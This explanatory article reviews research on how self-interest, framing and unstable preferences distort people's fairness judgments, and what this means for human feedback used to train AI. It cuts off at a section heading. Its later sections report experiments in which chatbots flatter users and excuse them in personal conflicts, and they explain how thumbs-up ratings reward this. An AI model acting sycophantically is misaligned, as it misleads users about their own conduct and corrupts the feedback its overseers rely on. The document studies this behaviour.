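# How People's Fairness Judgments Shift, and What That Does to Human Feedback for Training AI

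## What fairness feedback is and how it enters AI training

Fairness feedback is a record of people's judgments about fairness, such as whether a lender's algorithm treated an applicant justly or which of two chatbot answers is more even-handed. Developers collect these judgments to find out what the public will accept and to train AI systems. The same person may call a decision fair or unfair depending on what they stand to gain from it, how the facts are described, how much is at stake and what form their answer must take. A system trained on these judgments can learn those shifts too.

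Suppose a company is training a chatbot to advise loan officers. In one case, a lender has $10,000 and two applicants, a baker and a tailor, who each want all of it. The baker has repaid 90% of past loans and the tailor 60%. The chatbot writes two answers. One gives the baker the whole sum, and the other splits it in proportion to their repayment rates, with $6,000 for the baker and $4,000 for the tailor. A rater (anyone whose judgment ends up as data, whether a paid annotator, a survey participant or a user) reads both and clicks on the split as fairer. The software saves the case, the two answers and the click as one row, which is a training label. Developers call a collection of these rows preference data.

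The row doesn't record that a bank turned the rater down last year, or that this was the rater's ninetieth case of the afternoon. Anything that influenced the judgment but is missing from the data is hidden context, and nobody can recover it from the click alone.

### What a rater may mean by "fair"

The click may be about how the money was divided or how the lender reached the decision. Distributive fairness concerns whether the outcome follows the right rule for the situation. The usual rules are equity (people receive in proportion to what they contribute), equality and need. Procedural fairness concerns the process. Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012), which reviews about four decades of research on fairness at work, traces the study of procedural fairness to Thibaut and Walker's 1975 work on legal disputes. Disputants judged the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict, and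 Thibaut and Walker argued that a procedure seems fair when the parties can put their case. Leventhal later added other rules, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and the chance to get a mistake corrected. The tailor might accept the proportional split and still object that the lender never let him challenge an error in his repayment record.

Outcome favourability is whether a decision benefits the person judging it, and it differs from both kinds of fairness. As Colquitt puts it, people ask "Was that fair?" as well as "Was that good?", and hundreds of studies have found that the answers differ. For example, the tailor can welcome his $4,000 and still think the baker was treated unfairly.

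These judgments are less distinct in the data. When Folger and Konovsky surveyed employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise, judgments of the procedure best predicted commitment to the firm and trust in the supervisor, while distributive fairness and favourability were both associated with satisfaction with the pay. Across many studies, ratings of procedural and distributive fairness correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6. A rater asked only "how fair was this?" is therefore probably reporting a blend of these judgments, and an analyst who did not also ask about favourability has little chance of separating them afterwards.

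### The statistical criteria

Computer scientists usually define fairness as a property of many decisions at once, which they can check by counting. Under equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, a lender approves the same share of applicants from each group. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes equal error rates as having the same rate of false positives and the same rate of false negatives across groups. A false positive is a wrong prediction that an outcome will occur, and a false negative is a failure to predict one that does. The paper's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which produced more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones. Equal accuracy requires only that the share of correct decisions be the same in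 each group, regardless of how many mistakes are false positives or false negatives.

These criteria conflict even when the lender knows who would repay. Suppose 100 people apply from the north of town, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 apply from the south, 50 of whom would repay.

| Policy | Group | Approved | Good payers refused | Defaulters approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
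| Approve 60 from each group | North | 60% | 25% | 0% | 80% |
| Approve 60 from each group | South | 60% | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Approve everyone who will repay | North | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Approve everyone who will repay | South | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

To keep approval rates equal, the lender must refuse twenty people in the north who would repay and lend to ten in the south who would default. Avoiding those errors makes the approval rates unequal. Better engineering can't settle which policy is fairer, which is one reason researchers began asking ordinary people.

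*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies from the first decade or so of that work, with over 25,000 observations. Of these studies, 23 were from the United States and eleven were about criminal justice. The results do not identify one criterion that people consistently prefer. In an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues on criminal risk and skin cancer risk, equal selection rates best matched the choices of most respondents. Harrison and colleagues found that people preferred a criminal justice algorithm with equal false-positive rates to one with equal accuracy. Two studies of loans, by Saxena and colleagues and by Kasinidou and colleagues, used a case much like that of the baker and the tailor. Respondents compared an equal split, giving everything to the person with the higher repayment rate, and dividing the money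 in proportion to repayment rates, and they thought the proportional division was the fairest. Each experiment tested different criteria, however, so its results don't show how people would judge the ones it left out. Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a mathematical definition of fairness were more likely to reject it.

The review also shows that early studies measured perceived fairness loosely. Seven asked a single question on a 5-point or 7-point scale, sixteen borrowed scales that psychologists had written for human decision-makers, and three inferred fairness from which algorithm people preferred. No validated scale for algorithms existed. The studies mostly covered risk scores, hiring tools and recommenders, and the review came out before chatbots were in general use.

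Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can meet its formal fairness criterion and still seem unjust. In their view, this happens because people judge the system against their own, often mistaken, idea of how it works, and because they care about explanation, respect and the right to contest decisions. The framework is at an early stage and has no data yet, but it fits the older finding that people weigh procedure separately from outcome.

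### Four routes from a judgment to a system

Developers can use lay judgments to learn a fairness metric, a formula that scores how fair a set of decisions is. A common principle is that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, but it doesn't specify who counts as similar. Developers can show people pairs of loan applicants, ask whether the two deserve the same decision, and fit a measure of similarity to the answers. They then require the lending algorithm to treat applicants similarly when the measure rates them as similar. A cruder method is to pick, from a list of existing fairness criteria, the one that best matches people's choices, much as Srivastava and colleagues did.

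The loan example used pairwise comparison of AI outputs. Nobody writes a formula for fairness in this method. A rater picks the answer they think is better, and training on many such choices shapes how the model tends to respond.

Users also rate answers while using a product, with a thumbs-up button or a score. These ratings are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they come from people with real questions, but those people may want a particular reply. A tailor who asks a chatbot whether the bank treated him fairly has a personal stake in the answer, unlike a paid annotator reading about a stranger.

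The last route is public choice of principles, in which members of the public propose or vote on general rules, such as "treat people with the same repayment record alike", and the developer trains the model to follow the winning rules. One technique for this is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. This route uses far fewer judgments than the others, and each has more influence. An accident of wording in a vote can settle a rule that affects every answer, rather than spoiling one comparison among thousands.

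### From a click to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for the pairwise route. Developers start with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater picks one. Once developers have collected enough choices, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a single numerical score. In the final stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model's scores replace the raters' choices in this stage, so no human sees most of the answers.

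What links a score to a choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A, which splits the loan, has a score of 2, and answer B, which gives the baker everything, has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. This means the reward model predicts that raters will choose the split about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

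Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from raters' choices. Each recorded choice pushes the two scores apart or together, and under the usual training rule the strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the option the rater rejected. The model gave the split 73%, so a vote for the split pushes with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for the baker pushes the other way with a strength of 0.73. A choice caused entirely by an odd phrase in the question therefore has the most effect when it contradicts what the model had already learned. If 75 of 100 raters choose the split, the scores for this pair settle about 1.1 apart.

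In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three assumptions behind the procedure: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. They accept these assumptions as reasonable when one answer is plainly better than the other, but doubt them for judgments about values, which include judgments about fairness.

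### Disagreement, instability and bias

The 75-to-25 result could have arisen in at least three ways. The raters may disagree, with 75 firmly believing in splitting the loan, 25 firmly believing in rewarding the better payer, and all of them ready to answer the same way next week. Each rater's judgment may instead be unstable, so that all hundred lean towards the split but would choose it only three times out of four. Or many raters may have a consistent bias towards clicking on the left of the screen, where the split may always have appeared. Asking the same people again on the same screen would reproduce that bias.

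The reward model learns the same gap of 1.1 in every case, but the remedies differ. If raters disagree, developers have to decide whose view should count, and they might be justified in training different models for different users. If a rater's answers are unstable, developers can ask again or give those answers less weight. If the answers are biased, developers need a new screen. Common terms blur these differences. For example, a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), groups raters' mistakes and disagreements together as label noise, though it lists drift in a rater's labels over time as a separate problem.

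A consistent misreading is the hardest of these to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating items won't reveal that they are answering different questions. "Fair" is at least as open to interpretation. A rater who takes it to mean "the same for everyone" and one who takes it to mean "what each has earned" may actually agree about the loan. Detecting this takes interviews or statistical comparisons of how groups respond to particular items.

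### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

Research on gambling offers one explanation for why a person would give different answers to the same question. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people chose between two bets and also put a price on each. In one experiment, held in a Las Vegas casino, the safe bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price on the long shot.

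People probably reverse their preferences because choosing draws their attention to the odds, while naming a price makes them start from the amount they could win. When the prizes were film passes and dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen objections to the effect, designed an experiment to address them, and still found reversals. Later teams eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions unlike those of any rating task.

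Slovic concludes that for important, complex or unfamiliar choices, people often have no ready-made ranking to report. They form a "constructed preference" while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. The evidence is about bets, delayed payments and public goods, so applying it to fairness is an inference, though dividing a loan between two strangers is surely an unfamiliar choice too.

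A bleaker possibility is a non-attitude, where the person has no view but answers anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. Only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. They weren't slowly changing their minds, because answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the data almost exactly matched a model in which some people held steady views and the rest answered at random. Other questions fitted less well. People who had raised an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers about it under the same wording, which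 suggests that bad wording was not to blame.

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are hard to tell apart in rating data. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who scored the same exchange of hellos with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and another who scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. They call the first a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a view on, and the second a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. The scores show only that the answers changed. The researchers chose the labels by interpreting the content, and they grant that the categories overlap. Constructed preferences still carry some information about which considerations a person weighs when reminded of them. For example, the rater who split the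 loan may never have thought about lending before and may still care consistently that the tailor should get something.

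## Raters who gain or lose from the decision

Suppose the tailor himself rates the chatbot's two answers, one of which would give him $4,000 and the other nothing. If he chooses the split, he may be following a rule he believes in or he may want the money, and the recorded rating is the same either way. He may not know which motive led to his choice. Psychologists studied this problem for decades before anyone asked the public about algorithms, and they usually separate the two motives by controlling who gains.

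### Why fair tends to mean favourable

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study that Messick and Sentis published in 1979. Some people learned that they had worked on a task for ten hours and someone else for seven, and others learned the reverse. The seven-hour worker received $25, and Messick and Sentis asked what the ten-hour worker should get. People who had worked ten hours said $35.24 on average, very close to the $35.71 that equal hourly pay would give. People who had worked seven hours said $30.29 on average, about halfway between equal hourly pay and giving both people $25.

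Utz (2024) points out in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* that equal shares and proportional shares can both count as fair, so people can easily justify whichever suits them.

Thompson and Loewenstein applied the idea to bargaining in 1992, where it helped to explain why negotiations fail. In *Creating Convergence*, 98 business students negotiated in pairs over a road accident. They were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, with a reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the task, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants, and nine of 26 pairs failed to settle.

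Other pairs first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only about $4,700, and one pair in 23 failed to settle. This fits the explanation in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from people evaluating information selectively. The exercise made students consider evidence they would otherwise have discounted, without adding facts or changing anyone's stake. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

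In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments*, a popular article, offers another explanation of the mechanism. It draws on Epley and Caruso to argue that people judge fairness by how a situation feels, and that what feels good is usually what is good for them. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, stress that people accept a welcome decision without much thought but examine an unwelcome one closely. These accounts are compatible, since a bad feeling could start the search for faults. Bocian (2026), in *Egocentric biases in moral judgments of character and behavior*, adds that people often regard their moral judgments as objective even when self-interest has influenced them. If so, asking raters whether they were impartial won't reveal much.

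### A random pass or fail

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested whether people's own outcomes change how they judge an algorithm. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The algorithm supposedly decided who would earn the site's Master qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more, so the workers had a reason to care about the result.

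Each worker first read how the organisation had developed the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates by gender, age and race. The rates were nearly equal for some workers, all between 6.2% and 6.5%, and unequal for others, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Workers had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. They then predicted whether they would pass and entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their past work. There was no algorithm, and a random draw gave 292 of the 579 workers a pass and 287 a fail. The workers then rated six statements, such as "the process described is fair", on a 7-point scale. At the end the researchers explained the deception.

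Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair than workers who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Unequal error rates lowered the rating by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). Workers who had expected to pass also gave ratings about 0.66 points higher than those who had expected to fail, whatever result they received. For a worker who expected to pass, the fitted model gives these ratings:

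| Result | Similar error rates across groups | Unequal error rates across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

Someone who passed would thus rate the visibly unequal algorithm higher than someone who failed would rate the even-handed one.

Wang and colleagues compared the effect of losing the whole prize with the effect of reading one particular table of error rates, so their result doesn't show that self-interest generally matters two and a half times as much as discrimination. They tested only one set of unequal rates, and a wider gap might have had a larger effect. The table also didn't show whether the errors helped or harmed the groups with more of them, and being wrongly awarded a qualification is very different from being wrongly refused one.

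The experiment also had no group that rated the algorithm without receiving a result, so the 1.03-point gap could come from losers marking it down, winners marking it up, or both. Correcting only the losers' ratings would be a mistake, because the winners' ratings may be biased too. Result, error rates and expectation together explained only about 18% of the variation in workers' ratings.

Failing lowered women's ratings by about 0.56 points more than men's. It had the smallest effect on workers with more than a bachelor's degree, whose ratings barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that education helps people look beyond their own interests, but the 70 participants in the most educated group seem like weak evidence for that. The education and gender results also come from a model that tested 22 such interactions, and chance alone would make about one of them significant.

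Wang and colleagues gave workers descriptions of the algorithm that varied in how much information the organisation published, who built the algorithm, whether it learned from data or followed hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these details had a significant effect on its own, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness judgments. The workers may not have believed the descriptions. They also disagreed about what the details implied, and opposite reactions cancel out in an average. One worker wrote that the process needed human oversight, while another thought it somewhat fair because no employee could make an error.

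The development details changed how people reacted to unequal error rates. With the other details at their baseline settings, unequal rates lowered ratings by about 1.07 points when the algorithm came from an outside company, but by only about 0.10 when it came from the organisation's own computer scientists. Publishing more information made the drop about 0.49 points larger. Wang and colleagues speculate that workers gave an in-house team the benefit of the doubt, and that openness made them expect a higher standard.

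Procedure matters much more when people choose between systems before they have a result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, gave 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. Having a human make the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A right to human review after a rejection added 16 points, and an independent bias audit added 7. People may care less about procedure once they know the result, but the Mechanical Turk experiment differed in more than timing. The job seekers saw two systems side by side, which makes procedural differences obvious, and they stated a preference instead of rating fairness.

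### When a person makes the decision instead

The effect might be specific to algorithms if people particularly resent being rejected by a machine. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested this with the real allocation of presentation and project topics in 39 courses at a German university. In some courses, the lecturer announced that an AI would allocate the topics according to students' preferences. In others, the lecturer claimed to be doing it and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. The same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. Lecturers also told students in some courses that the process was fair.

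Neither the decision-maker nor the reassurance about fairness affected the ratings of the 329 students. Average fairness was between 3.66 and 3.79 on a 5-point scale in all four groups, and the data were about five times as likely if the decision-maker made no difference as if it did. But students who gave more positive answers to the question "How favorable was the topic allocation for you personally?" rated the allocation, the procedure and the explanation as fairer, and also thought they had been treated better personally.

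Choi and Chao did find a difference between AI and human decisions, in six experiments with 2,794 participants. In one, students imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled the dispute, in the student's favour or against it. Losing rather than winning lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points on a 7-point scale, and the AI's by about 0.89. When American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus, the drops were 2.35 points for the manager and 1.51 for the AI. Winners saw no significant difference in fairness between the manager and the AI, but losers rated the AI as fairer, by 0.72 points in the internship dispute and 0.53 in the bonus dispute.

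The AI advantage appeared again when participants imagined losing their job after a speeding accident, but not when the punishment was milder. To find out why it arises, Choi and Chao gave students a dot-clicking test and told them all, regardless of how well they did, that either an AI or a research assistant had judged their performance unsatisfactory. Students saw the AI as less emotional, and those who saw the decision-maker as less emotional tended to think it was fairer.

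In the last experiment, every participant lost the bonus dispute, and some also read that AI can learn the biases of the managers whose decisions it trains on. Participants again rated AI as fairer than the manager when there was no such reminder, but Choi and Chao found no significant difference when there was one. The evidence that the reminder itself lowered AI's rating is weaker than this result suggests, because their analysis compared each group with the average of all three. The AI without the reminder was 0.14 points above that average, the AI with it was 0.01 above, and the manager, by subtraction, was about 0.15 below. The figure the paper gives for AI with and without the reminder is the same comparison with the average, so it doesn't directly test the difference between them.

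*When AI is fairer than humans* similarly reports that people thought the maker of an unfair decision was fairer and more moral when they themselves benefited than when someone else did. This bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI than when it was a human. AI doesn't have an advantage in every setting, however. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) described police decisions that led to either a fall in crime or no change, with no personal gain involved, and people judged an algorithm less fair than an officer.

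How fairness ratings of a human and an AI compare depends on how many of the raters lost out from the decision. If a company surveys only rejected applicants, they could rate its software as fairer than its managers, even if successful applicants would rate the two as equally fair.

### Group interest and demographics

A rater with nothing personal to gain may still belong to a group that would benefit. Utz ran two experiments on how people trade off fairness against an advantage for their own group. Participants imagined applying for a loan and saw how often the bank's algorithm had lent to people who could not repay. In the version that favoured men, it had made this mistake for 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women. In the unbiased version, the rates were 8.3% and 8.4%. Utz expected women to judge the algorithm that favoured men more harshly than men did.

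Men and women gave the biased algorithm similar ratings, 5.20 and 5.06, on a 7-point scale of how much it disadvantaged certain groups. They differed more on the unbiased version, which women rated at 5.00 and men at 4.49. The second experiment widened the gap in error rates to 12.8% versus 4.2%, but women and men still gave the biased algorithm nearly the same rating. Utz suggests that women drew on their knowledge of society, and so suspected a lending algorithm of discrimination even when the numbers looked equal.

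Utz also sees a subtle self-interest in the men, who recognised the bias but were not much less willing to let the algorithm decide. The data give this reading little support, because women's willingness hardly fell either. If self-interest were the explanation, women's willingness should have fallen more than men's. Among people in the second experiment who had understood the error rates, it fell by 0.26 points for women and 0.64 for men, though the difference between them was not significant.

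These experiments are a weak test of group interest. In the first, only 47% of those who saw the version favouring men could say afterwards that it favoured men. Some participants may also have seen lending to people who can't repay as a harm rather than a favour. Participants didn't receive decisions themselves, so they had no actual gain to weigh against the unfairness.

Other evidence suggests that group position does matter. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that people who depend on welfare benefits are the most sceptical about using AI to allocate those benefits. Becker (2026) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Munich in which job applicants encountered an AI avatar and were then all rejected. Applicants whose skin colour differed from the avatar's were more likely to blame bias. Yet those who felt most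 unfairly treated shared only the avatar's gender or only its skin colour, which is hard to explain as simple loyalty to one's own group.

Surveys that compare demographic groups usually find small differences. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans whether an algorithm for bail decisions could fairly use each of eight facts about a defendant, including past offences, age, gender and race. They expected respondents' own age, gender and race to affect their views on using those same facts, but found no support for this. White respondents thought using juvenile felonies was less fair than other respondents did, although white Americans are less likely to be arrested as juveniles.

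Political leaning was more clearly associated with ratings, which rose by 0.24 points with each step from very liberal to very conservative on a five-point scale, or about one point between the extremes. People across the scale still ranked the eight facts in much the same order. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records at least 0.7 points lower than people who had not. Gender, age, race and education also had no significant effect on ratings overall in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

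Interests may still affect fairness judgments despite these results, because gender and race are poor measures of what someone has at stake in a particular decision, and most people in the bail survey had never attended a hearing. The survey could also have missed small effects. The associations it did find don't establish causes, because people who have attended a hearing may differ from others in many ways.

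### Did the losers notice real faults?

A person who loses from a decision may call it unfair because it was unfair. If the lender's software has misread the tailor's repayment record, he is better placed than the baker to know that. His low rating is then evidence about the software, and a developer who adjusts the rating upwards to correct for self-interest loses that evidence.

Random assignment answers much of this objection in the Mechanical Turk experiment. Workers who passed and workers who failed were, on average, equally skilled and equally suspicious of algorithms, and they had read the same range of descriptions, so prior knowledge can't explain the gap. But the result itself was new information, because a skilled worker who failed, unlike one who passed, had just seen what looked like a mistake.

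Wang and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that failing also lowered the fairness ratings given by workers who had predicted a fail, and who should have been less inclined to see the result as an error. But workers were asked to predict what the algorithm would decide, not what they deserved. One woman over 54 predicted a fail because she thought the system was biased against women and older people, so a fail would have confirmed the fault she had already found. All the results were random, so the workers who distrusted theirs were right, but workers who passed were happier with the same process.

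The objection is weaker against the lawsuit experiment. Both sides had the same file and no experience of the accident, and both were guessing a number the judge had already set. They could have noticed different facts only if their roles led them to read the same pages differently. Participants in the bonus and internship disputes also had no work record of their own that could show the decision was wrong. But Choi and Chao dropped 66 of the 243 students in the internship study, some because they could not recall the decision or who had made it. If losers and winners failed these checks for different reasons, the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

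In one experiment in *When AI is fairer than humans*, people thought a decision-maker was fairer after an unfair decision that benefited them than after a fair one that left them worse off. If they had been responding to faults they noticed in the decision, the result should have been the opposite.

The university study can't answer the objection, because which courses supposedly had an AI was randomised, but which students got the topics they wanted was not. Students who called the allocation unfavourable may have been right that it served them badly, or they may have disliked the procedure and rated everything lower, including favourability, since one survey asked about both after the allocation. Esch and colleagues describe favourability as an evaluation made afterwards, not an objective measure. The two judgments are extremely strongly associated, but that doesn't establish which influenced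 the other. Similarly, benefit recipients may distrust AI because they stand to lose from it or because they know how welfare offices make mistakes.

### Recruiting raters

A developer who recruits raters from a system's own users should find out what the system decided about each of them. Demographic quotas are no substitute, because a panel with equal numbers of men and women could still consist mostly of people whose loans the bank approved.

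The resulting error can be large. Suppose one lender approves 80% of applicants and another approves 50%, and both ask all their applicants to rate the procedure. If the 1.03-point effect applied to loans, the first lender would score about 0.31 points higher even if the two procedures were identical. That is about three-quarters of the 0.40 points by which unequal error rates lowered the Mechanical Turk algorithm's rating. The lenders could avoid this error by comparing ratings from approved applicants separately from those of refused applicants. If they use a single average, it should at least give the two groups the same weights for both lenders.

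Paid strangers with no stake in the case avoid the problem, so they are the obvious choice for pairwise comparisons when one answer would benefit the people concerned. But they lack the knowledge that comes with a stake. Raters who have never applied for a loan won't know which questions a lender tends to get wrong, and the people who had attended a bail hearing saw something in juvenile records that others had not. It therefore makes sense to recruit affected people as well and keep their ratings separate, so that a low rating from someone the bank refused can prompt a check of the record. Ratings from users who judge a chatbot's advice about their own affairs should be handled the same way. For general rules, people can also choose before they know which position they will hold.

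Instructions that warn raters about bias probably won't help, since a similar warning did little for the litigants. Asking raters for the best reason against their own answer has more support, though the evidence comes from lawsuits, not rating tasks. The data should also include each rater's actual outcome, taken from the system's own records where possible, and separate ratings of fairness and favourability. Raters' own reports of how well they did aren't enough because, as with the students and their topics, those reports may depend on how fairly raters think they were treated.

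## Ratings from users whom an AI's answer concerns

Suppose the tailor shouted at the loan officer who refused him, and later asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong. He rates the reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and nobody else rates it. No money depends on the reply, but it can still be good or bad news for him. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users more than the facts justify. A sycophantic reply is good news for the tailor, as a pass was for the Mechanical Turk workers, so he will probably rate it more highly than it deserves.

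### Experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written a post on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o had excused them. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, and others read a reply in the same style that made the readers' criticisms.

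In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one version of the model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows the estimated effect of a reply that took the participant's side, compared with one that criticised them, in points on a 7-point scale.

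| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The third row is closest to what a thumbs-up button records. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that left people less willing to apologise or change. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

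Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical chatbot. Asking users whether a reply was even-handed may therefore not reveal flattery.

In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, which weakens it as evidence of bias. The critical chatbot condemned everyone, including people who had behaved well and had good reason to give it a low rating. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because Reddit's readers had condemned all four posters, but the participants had nothing of their own at stake. These experiments, like the one on Mechanical Turk, had no neutral condition, so we can't tell whether participants rewarded approval, penalized criticism or did both. Cheng and colleagues found neutral replies hard to write because people often took them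 as quiet approval.

### Models that excuse both sides

The same team gave eleven AI models 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had condemned the poster. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because readers had condemned every poster in the set, so any disagreement with them counted as siding with the user, even if the model simply had different moral standards.

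Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, dealt with this by testing both sides of the same conflict. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the readers had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Each of eleven models then gave a one-word verdict on each version. A model that found neither narrator at fault was agreeing with whoever told the story. The models did this in 48% of pairs on average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 15%, and the small Llama model had the highest, 68%.

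These rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that decided each verdict by coin toss would clear both sides in 25% of pairs without favouring anyone. A model that was reluctant to blame people could also score highly.

Alexis Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, checked the retold stories and found that 52% had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out what the wrongdoer did, clearing the wrongdoer is reasonable. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

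Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in May 2026 with 1,000 pairs. They ran it through both the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use and the consumer apps, where companies may add their own instructions.

| Model | Cleared both sides, programming interface | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
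|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides roughly twice as often in the app as through the programming interface, and DeepSeek's model about half as often. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps were responsible. Their results suggest that a developer who collects ratings in an app should test for sycophancy there too. Through the programming interface, the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models did about as well as the same companies' best 2025 models in *ELEPHANT*, so a year of development doesn't seem to have solved the problem.

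### Politeness, warmth and one-sided stories

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be ordinary politeness. Klem and Peters also measured validation, which means affirming the user's feelings or perspective, and found it in about 89% to 96% of the apps' replies to people whom Reddit's readers had condemned. But a good friend might say "I can see why you were angry" before explaining that shouting was wrong. The scores, which GPT-4o assigned, are also uncertain. When two people checked 100 of the replies, they agreed with each other on 79 but with GPT-4o on only about two-thirds. The one-word verdicts are better evidence because they need no such interpretation.

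In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a friendly tone explained the high ratings by writing a warm, informal version and a neutral version of each reply. Tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings, on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends. Warmth may still help to make models sycophantic. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that trains a chatbot to be friendly could therefore also make it flattering, even without using any ratings from users.

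The chatbot also has only the user's account. The tailor may not mention that the loan officer had already offered him an appeal, so a reply that excuses him could be reasonable given what he wrote. But missing information can't fully explain why models excuse users, because Reddit's readers also saw only the author's account and still condemned the authors whom the models excused. Flattering replies also seem to make the imbalance worse. In the experiments, they were less likely than critical replies to mention or consider the other person's perspective, so users who had left it out got little help in noticing the omission.

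### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

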